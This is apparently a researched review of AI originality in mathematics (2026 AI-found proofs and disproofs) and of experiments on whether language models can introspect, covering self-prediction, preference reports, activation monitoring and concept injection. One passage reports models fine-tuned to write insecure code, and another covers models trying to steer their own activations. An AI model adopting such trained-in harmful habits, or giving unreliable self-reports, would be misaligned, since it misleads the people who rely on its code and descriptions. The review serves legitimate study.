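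Knowing who wrote a text might also affect how people judge it. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.72 when they were labeled "human", 4.52 when they were labeled "AI" and 4.37 when they had no label. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only about 250 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point. Timing may matter too, because readers who see a label from the start have no earlier opinion to revise. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-made pictures, cites evidence that people lower their ratings when they judge a work blind and then learn that it is by AI.

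Chakrabarty and colleagues' result is strong evidence about short passages of prose, but the task limits what it can show about originality. The model had trained on everything the author had published and was asked to imitate that author's style. The excerpts still had to be new, and the researchers argue that choosing words and a voice for new content goes beyond pastiche. In Boden's terms this is exploratory creativity, because the model was working within a style the author had already created. The 450-word excerpts were also too short to test whether a model can build a plot whose early events matter hundreds of pages later.

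## The 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture and the proofs that followed

Originality is easier to look for in mathematics than in fiction, because a proof is either right or wrong and experts can compare its steps with the published literature. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had settled a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved the answer that Erdős and most experts believed. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked, along with comments from each of the nine mathematicians.

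### Erdős's grid and his conjecture

If the points lie along a line, one unit apart, there are n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A square grid has about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. When the coordinates are whole numbers, each point has eight others at distance √5, such as the one two steps across and one step up. If we shrink the grid until √5 becomes 1, there are about 4n pairs at distance 1. Some longer distances are better still:

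| Squared distance | Points at that distance from a given point | Pairs among n points (roughly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 8 | 4n |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 | 8n |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 | 16n |

The primes in the table all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and each new one doubles the count. But each is larger than the last, and the grid has to be wide compared with the distance, or too many points will be near an edge and lack some of their neighbours. A grid of n points has room for a number of primes roughly proportional to log n / log log n. This gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant.

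As n grows, C/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the maximum number of pairs would be less than n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is much higher. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

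### How the disproof works

The model generalised Erdős's grid by treating its points as numbers. The point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. If a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. The size of a + bi is √(a² + b²), and the distance between two points is the size of their difference.

Some ordinary primes can be factored in the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair always gives a number of size √65, but different choices give different numbers: (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each new prime adds another choice between two factors, so it doubles the count in the table.

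Among the Gaussian integers, a prime gives at most one such pair, but in larger number systems it can give many. A number field is made by adding roots of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions, so that one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify each number in it. Adding i gives a field of degree 2, because a + bi needs two fractions, and adding √5 as well gives degree 4. In one field of degree 64, the prime 101 splits into 32 pairs of factors, so 101 alone allows 2³² combinations, or about 4 billion.

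The version of the proof by Alon and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose an endless sequence of fields whose degree, 2f, grows without limit, and in each of which 101 breaks into f pairs of factors. The fields must also meet a technical condition that stops their whole numbers from spreading out too much as the degree rises.
2. Use the factors to make numbers of size exactly 1. Dividing a number by its mirror image does this, as in (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. One complication is that some combinations of factors do not correspond to any number in the field. To get round it, sort the combinations into classes, take the class with the most members, and use ratios between them. If we also allow powers of the factors, this gives at least u^f numbers of size 1, where u is a constant that can be as large as the proof needs.
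3. Read each number in all the ways the field allows. For example, √5 can be read as 2.236… or as −2.236…, and the arithmetic works either way. Each number has f essentially different readings as a complex number, and together they are the coordinates of a point in a space of 2f dimensions. The whole numbers of the field, divided by a fixed power of 101, form a regular grid in this space.
4. Keep only the points whose coordinates all have size at most R, a fixed number. There are at most C^f of them, for some constant C. In these fields, a number that has size 1 in one reading has size 1 in every reading. Adding such a number moves each coordinate by a distance of exactly 1, so a point that was not too near the edge stays within the limit.
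5. Project the points back to the plane by keeping only one reading of each number. No two points land in the same place, and the steps of size 1 still have size 1.

The result is a set of n points, where n is at most C^f. On average, each point has at least B^f others at distance 1, for some constant B greater than 1. Because both bounds are exponential in f, the average number of neighbours at distance 1 is at least a fixed power of n. If C were 1,000 and B were 2, each point would have about n^0.1 such neighbours on average, and the number of pairs would grow like n^1.1. Erdős had conjectured that the number of pairs could not grow like n raised to any fixed power above 1.

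The actual gain is much smaller. The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, and n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, later improved the exponent to 1.014. When n is 10¹⁰⁰, n^0.014 is about 25. An exponent of 1.014 is still far below the upper limit of 4/3.

### What was new and what people contributed

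Much of the proof was already in the literature. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite sequences of suitable fields, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built some in which infinitely many primes split completely. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument about sorting combinations into classes. Other mathematicians had counted numbers of size 1 in a fixed field, or used infinite sequences of fields to design error-correcting codes. According to Alon and colleagues, a new ingredient was to count numbers of size 1 while letting the degree of the field grow without limit. The model also identified this as a way to answer a question about points in a plane.

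Sawin explains why people could easily have missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one richer field and take ever larger sets of points from it. Every choice of field gives Erdős's original bound again, so there is no sign that changing the field would help. The model instead fixed the size limit on the points and let the field grow.

OpenAI gave the mathematicians the model's chain of thought. In one passage, the model wrote that the best arrangements might require number systems of enormous degree, and that this might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar observed that most of the reasoning was an attempt to disprove the conjecture. The model tried a wide range of ideas and dropped them quickly, then became methodical after a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that". These passages are evidence, though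 not proof, that the model did more than recall a finished solution.

People chose the problem and made the result easier to understand. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website of Erdős's problems, worked out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026). OpenAI gave its model a collection of Erdős problems, including this one. The model had no special training for mathematics and produced the proof in one attempt without further help. OpenAI's researchers then improved the exposition with help from the company's coding agent, Codex. Outside mathematicians checked the argument, and Sawin simplified it by showing that a single prime is enough, where the model had used many at once.

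A different system later came close to repeating the discovery. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it drafted a 22-page argument with the same central design. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was a fluke. It is not a fair comparison of ability, though, because the researchers chose the problem already knowing that an AI system could solve it.

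### How original the mathematicians thought it was

Shankar, one of the most favourable commentators, thought the proof showed that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Noga Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement and noted that many excellent researchers had tried and failed to solve the problem.

Bloom was impressed but less surprised once he saw how the counterexample worked. He listed four conditions that a human discoverer would have had to meet:

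- They would have to spend a lot of time on the problem.
- They would have to try seriously to disprove the conjecture, even though Erdős had often said he believed it.
- They would have to think it worthwhile to extend the grid to other number fields.
- They would have to know enough class field theory, a specialised part of number theory, to see that existing results could finish the job.

Few people would have met all four. Bloom credits the model's success to great patience and wide technical knowledge. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine of them would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one, but that no one had a particular reason to ask.

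These explanations show why nobody had found the proof before, but they do not make it unoriginal. Human mathematicians also make discoveries by persisting with an unpopular approach or by knowing two fields that few others know. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to construct a counterexample himself, had thought of letting the degree grow but found it "very scary" to work with. He warned that proofs often look obvious once they are finished. In Boden's terms, the proof seems both combinational and exploratory, since it joined two distant fields and worked within the existing rules of mathematics.

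Wood also raised a problem with giving credit, because the model's paper did not properly cite several closely related ideas. Mathematicians would assume that a human author who left them out had thought of them independently, but they cannot assume this about a model trained on much of the literature.

### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do. Learning that it was a disproof "came as a big relief". He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not claim that this had happened.

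To make this intuition more precise, he described an informal measure of difficulty that he had discussed with colleagues. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints, encoded as briefly as possible in zeros and ones. The harder the proof, the more hints the expert should need before they can reconstruct it. But an expert could also do without a hint of k digits by trying all 2^k possible hints of that length. Gowers therefore suggested measuring difficulty by something like

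2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints and t is the time the expert needs once they have them. Longer hints reduce t but increase 2^k, so the difficulty of a proof is the smallest total that any set of hints can achieve. With some invented numbers:

| Length of hints (k) | 2^k | Time needed (t) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,001 |
| 5 | 32 | 2,000 | 2,032 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 1,124 |
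| 15 | 32,768 | 10 | 32,778 |

This imaginary proof has a difficulty of 1,124. The formula is only a starting point, and Gowers notes that it leaves out the time spent exploring wrong hints. It should also count a surprising hint as longer than an expected one.

His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. This would take only one binary digit if a proof and a disproof were equally likely, but log₂(20), or about 4.3, for an expert who thought there was a 5% chance that the conjecture was false. His next hint is a general-purpose move that leads the expert to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested another hint, to let the degree of the number fields grow while keeping the primes small. He thought this would help a great deal but would probably still leave some difficult work.

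Gowers did not put numbers on these hints, but if they came to 17 binary digits in total, 2^k would be about 131,000. He suspected that a proof by Guth and Katz, who in effect solved a related Erdős problem about distances, would need quite a bit more help. If it needed 40 digits, 2^k would be about a trillion. A system that can test ideas with little compute might manage the first search but not the second. On this view, the model succeeded because the proof was unexpected but needed only a few hints.

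Nobody has yet measured the length of a set of hints in this way, so the argument is a hypothesis about what is easy for AI. Gowers called it wild speculation. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions would be harder to explain away.

### The proofs that followed

The next famous result was also a counterexample, this time to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a map moves the points of a space by polynomial formulas and stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then polynomial formulas can also undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found the counterexample in July with the model Claude Fable 5, after another mathematician suggested the problem. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the Fields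 medallist Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The result fits Gowers's suspicion about counterexamples, but not the idea that a model finds them just by trying many things.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Only 78 of them (21%) were counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved about 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), most results came from a single prompt and took an average of about three hours' worth of computing. The prompt included an instruction to solve the problem even if it was open, so people supplied the question but usually no mathematical direction.

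OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on about 9% of them. That is remarkable for problems that experts had left unsolved, but the list of successes alone would be misleading about the model's reliability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve. That information would help test Gowers's idea, because one could check whether the failures needed longer hints.

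Of the October results, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the hardest to explain as a search through familiar ideas. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems that no one knows how to solve quickly. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and uses a strange recursive construction. A code here is a way of writing a possible solution with so much repetition that a few random checks can reveal whether it is good. The new code was neither of the two she named as familiar, and she still suspected that a more natural one would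 work. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, but the result was confirmed in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof.

Other October proofs relied more on existing ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative" even though they used one of his own techniques. He was astonished that the technique worked on two such different problems. Another October proof made major progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that, if true, would give very precise estimates of how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Jonathan Keating found that the proof combined many things people had already tried.

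Alpöge and an internal version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Independent experts confirmed the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, the next day. The work was less autonomous than the unit distance disproof. In a letter reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he set them on the path of combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Claude's advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge supplied some of the hints, perhaps including the most valuable ones.

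The length of the proof does not show how many hints it would need, because a short idea can require a long verification. Other evidence suggests that it contains new ideas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes a March interview in which Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. But James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, thought it too early to say how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

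A wider count gives little support to the idea that AI is especially good at finding counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This undermines the distinction between proofs and disproofs that had reassured Gowers. His more general idea could still be right, since a proof can also need few hints. But the Unique Games proof makes it harder to believe that models succeed only when the missing idea is familiar.

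These results do not clearly meet the standard for transformational creativity that Franceschelli and Musolesi set in April, which was something like a new non-Euclidean geometry. The Unique Games code is a new tool for answering an old question, whereas a new geometry would give mathematicians different questions to ask.

### Choosing questions and judging ideas

People had already posed each of these famous problems, and had often spent decades showing why the answer mattered. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, says that a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while models have done their best autonomous work by going through a long list of problems and solving some of them. When it announced the unit distance result, OpenAI itself said that people would go on choosing which problems matter.

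The supply of good problems is limited, and in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warns that people are now using them up without replacing them. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a large AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason not to share promising directions. If Tao is right, progress will depend more on whether models can find good questions of their own.

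Researchers have also tested models on a related skill, judging which research ideas are promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

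With only 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would reach 60% about 4 times in 100, so even the best score is weak evidence of any ability to judge proposals. The results are about AI safety and may not apply to mathematics, but they suggest that judgement has not improved along with the ability to solve problems. A likely reason is that developers can train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, but no program can check whether a research proposal is worth pursuing.

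Mathematicians also build theories, which are sets of concepts that explain why results are true and suggest what to ask next. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. Bloom thought the unit distance disproof mainly taught mathematicians that deep number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected. But he noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that researchers adapted the disproof's technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

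Litt says that many people in his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, work on long programmes of research rather than single problems. When he wrote in May, AI had had little effect there, though he did not expect that to last. Gowers guessed that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

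## Whether a model can predict itself better than an observer can

Testing a model for self-knowledge is harder than checking a proof it wrote, because an accurate self-description may come from evidence that anyone could use. Researchers therefore test whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than an observer with the same evidence.

### A robot that heard its own voice

A 2015 robot demonstration shows why the comparison matters. *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, by Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, uses a puzzle devised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Three robots each receive one of five pills, which they cannot tell apart. Three of the pills are harmless, and the other two leave a robot unable to speak. A tester asks the robots which pill they received, and they have to prove their answers.

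The researchers tapped three small humanoid robots on the head in place of giving them pills, and secretly muted two of them. The third robot went through these steps:

1. It tried to prove that it had not taken a silencing pill, but it had too little information.
2. It said "I don't know".
3. It heard its own voice and recorded that it had spoken.
4. It applied a rule the researchers had given it, that a robot cannot speak after taking a silencing pill.
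5. It proved that its pill was harmless and announced that it now knew.

Some news reports took this as evidence of some self-consciousness. REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a reply from a European research project, called that a gross exaggeration, because the robot needed only simple logic and a memory of what it had said. Bringsjord did not believe the robots were self-conscious either.

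The robot connected an event in the room to itself and drew a correct conclusion about its own condition. But it had no private information about its pill, so a person who knew the rule and noticed which robot had spoken could have concluded the same thing.

### Training models to predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with language models. The researchers recorded a model's answers to many questions, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 30,000 examples to predict features of its own answers. They also fine-tuned a different model on the same number and kind of examples about the first model. Both models then predicted the first model's answers on sets of tasks that neither had trained on, without writing out any reasoning.

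In one example, the model is asked what the second character of its answer would be if it were asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u", so an observer that expected "Everest" would wrongly predict "v". The researchers asked for a feature of the answer because a model could produce the full answer just by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked". They found the correct prediction by giving the model the phrase in a separate conversation.

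Each model predicted itself better than the other model could:

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage cannot be explained just by one model being more capable. More training did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. However, the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

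The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. This training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. This is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised facts about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then picking out the second letter. This would explain why self-prediction failed on longer answers, since a model may be able to work out one word internally but probably not a whole story. When models had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether a film review they would write would be positive, they did no better than always guessing the most common result.

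Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5%.

If self-simulation is the explanation, the model predicts itself well by running its own computation, which it can do without observing that computation or having a second-order representation of it. Similarly, a person can find out how they would answer a riddle by answering it silently, and still not know how they arrived at the answer. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage in modelling themselves, but does not think these results show any explicit awareness of their own processing.

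### Whether similarity explains the advantage

A model might learn to predict its own behaviour more easily than another model could, even without private information, because the other model differs from it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raised this objection to Binder's experiment, in which the observers differed from the model in many ways. A better observer would be much more similar to the model, for example one with the same design and training data but a different random starting point.

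They tested 21 open models, without fine-tuning, on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the probabilities the model gave the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model questions about the sentences, such as which was better English, and recorded how strongly it favoured each possible reply. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its replies should match its own direct preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

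A model's replies matched another model's directly measured preferences better when the two models were more alike, but they matched its own preferences no better than this similarity would predict. The correlation between a model's replies and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25. The models judged grammar well both in their replies and in their directly measured preferences, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. A similar experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

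This is consistent with Binder's main finding, because Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. It suggests that models, at least the open ones available in early 2025, do not automatically have reliable access to the probabilities they use to generate text.

More recent results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and found that a model trained on the other's behaviour did just as well. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used records of their past behaviour to predict how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.19, while those of an outside model with the same records correlated at 0.28. Models also predicted themselves no better than they predicted another model from its records. The useful information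 therefore seems to have been in the records.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite for explanations. A model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an outside model's explanation did, even when the outside model was stronger. But the outside models came from different families, so the objection about similarity applies here too, and explanations from a nearly identical model would be a better comparison.

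### The requirement to beat any equally cheap method

An experiment can include only a few observers, and another observer might always predict the model better. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* therefore requires self-reports to be more reliable than any method an observer could use with the same amount of computation. It shows why accuracy is not enough with the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but only by reading the thermometer, as anyone else could.

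The paper applied this idea to models' reports of their temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models that read the same sentences, and no model did better than chance.

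Taken literally, the requirement may also rule out Binder's positive result. Anyone with access to the model can ask it to continue "Near the summits of Mount" and look at the second letter of its output, which takes little computation and is more reliable than the model's prediction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* nevertheless cites Binder's result as evidence of privileged access. The disagreement is partly that Binder's comparison can show that a model has information another model lacks, while the stricter requirement tests whether self-reports save outsiders any work. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, since one could just run the model.

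### Describing habits learned in training

Self-reports would be more useful if they explained why a model behaves as it does. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices, without naming the habit. Models trained on risky choices could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. Song and colleagues report that other models, trained to write insecure code, gave descriptions such as "The code I write is insecure".

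Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could describe more detailed preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five ways, including ceiling height and floor area. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

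score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each w is a weight, and each a is the amount of a feature that the option has, adjusted to a common scale. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −60, for example, he preferred low ceilings. Because the weights were random, a model could not guess the preferences from common sense.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They estimated the weights that the models had actually learned from their choices between new options. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature. They later gave the models examples of accurate reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that guided the choices:

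| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The final scores are close to the best human result, which is about 0.80. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' descriptions of preferences that the researchers had not taught them, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

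The models reported their weights in conversations that did not include their choices, so they were not reading their preferences off their own recent output. But they may still have been recalling stored facts. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices changes the same network that answers questions about Macbeth, so it could teach the model both to choose low ceilings and to say that it prefers them. The model could then report the preference without examining how it makes decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A second model trained on the same choices might describe the preferences equally well.

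There is some direct evidence that training on behaviour can change self-descriptions. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned a small model to begin its answers with particular words. The model then became better at predicting, when asked, what its first word would be, although it had never been trained on that question. Song and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the insecure code, which is that the original training text may already have linked such code with descriptions of it as dangerous.

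Models do not always learn to describe their decisions when they learn to make them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate reports lagged far behind accurate decisions during training and then appeared suddenly. This delay makes it less likely that learning to make decisions is enough to teach a model to describe them. It does not show whether the later reports depend on the process that makes the decisions, so the paper calls for mechanistic evidence.

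### Labels made from a model's activations

Questions about a model's activations come closer to testing whether it can monitor its present state. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, showed a model a series of sentences about moral and immoral actions, each with a label of 0 or 1. The labels came from the model's own activations. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the activations into a list of numbers h, chose a direction w, and calculated

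w · h

They gave sentences with high values one label and sentences with low values the other. The model then had to label a new sentence.

One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were the directions along which the activations varied most, in descending order. Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on directions with more variation than on those with less. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

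But a model computes its activations from the sentence, so the sentence may be enough to work out the label. "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" instead of "loved" will probably differ along the moral direction, and a model can tell them apart from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation in two ways.

For the directions of greatest variation, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the vectors that represent the words before the network has processed them in context. With the same number of examples, the classifier matched or beat the model's accuracy. For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before calculating it. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what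 it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

The classifier's success means that the original task does not require private access, though a model could still have used such access. The result with shuffled labels is stronger evidence against access, but the test is very demanding. A person who can report being angry might not be able to report an arbitrary pattern of activity across their neurons. Models might likewise have access to a few important states without being able to report every direction a researcher chooses.

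Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment on conflicting beliefs, where a prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, contradicting the model's knowledge that it is Paris. The model had to predict labels based on how strongly its activations favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B scored 46% on the labels for the true answer and 54% on those for the false one. Classifiers that saw only the equivalent of "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55% on the same labels.

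Ji-An's experiments also tested whether models could control their activations, for example by writing a sentence that would receive a particular label. A model could do this by writing something kind or cruel. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed this option by making the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave the model a score calculated from its activations and told it to raise the score, without explaining what it measured.

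Across four open models and three sets of sentences, the effects were small and inconsistent. With emotionally neutral sentences, activations in the middle of the network drifted in the positive direction even when the researchers rewarded negative ones or gave random scores, so the feedback cannot explain most of the change. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the experiment doesn't show whether the leading models could do better.

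## Whether a model can notice a change to its own internal state

In the labelling experiments, a model could often work out its activations from the sentence it was given. Concept injection prevents this because the researcher changes the activations but not the text, so the text gives no clue about the change. Lindsey published the best-known experiments of this kind in October 2025, using Claude models that are now more than a year old.

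### How concept injection works

A network processes each token through a series of layers, and the researcher works with the activations at one of them. The steps are as follows:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it starts to reply.
2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the result for bread. This leaves a list of numbers, v, that is specific to bread.
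3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add a multiple of v to its activations, h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. On normal trials, the researcher skips the last step. In one of Lindsey's trials, the injected pattern stood for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

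Naming an injected concept is easier than detecting the injection, because adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question is. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested naming by starting each model's reply with a statement that it had detected an injected thought about a certain word, then recording which word the model predicted next. The models did not have to detect anything, because the supplied statement already reported a detection. Nemotron predicted the injected word in 93 of 99 cases, and Mamba-3 did so in 49 of 101.

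Detection is harder to explain away, because the pattern for bread has no obvious connection with the word "yes". To answer correctly, the model must in effect work out whether its activations fit the rest of the conversation, and it must do so before it mentions bread. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, brought up amphitheatres unprompted and then corrected itself, but by then anyone reading the reply could have guessed the concept. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before naming it, named it correctly and wrote coherently.

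### Hits and false alarms

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength Lindsey found. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. The models usually didn't report weaker injections, while very strong ones made them ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Most other Claude models did worse.

Whether 20% is impressive depends on how often the model says "yes" when nothing has happened. Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials with an injection and 100 without. A "yes" on an injected trial is a hit, and a "yes" on a normal trial is a false alarm. The first three models in this table are imaginary:

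| Model | Hits (out of 100) | False alarms (out of 100) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Leans towards yes | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Opus 4.1 (roughly) | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The model that always says yes is right on every trial with an injection, but its answers don't distinguish those trials from the ones without. The third model has three times as many hits as Opus 4.1 but is worse at telling the two kinds of trial apart. The comparison slightly understates Opus 4.1's performance, because a hit for Opus 4.1 also required naming the right concept.

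Lindsey observed no false alarms in 100 normal trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but even at that rate a model would almost never answer "yes" in 20 of 100 trials by chance. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore good evidence of an injection. A "no" is much weaker evidence that there was none, since 80 of the 180 "no" answers in the table are wrong.

An injection might also make a model agree with anything. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions that the model would normally answer with "no", and injections did not make it say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about bread. To test this, Lindsey told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

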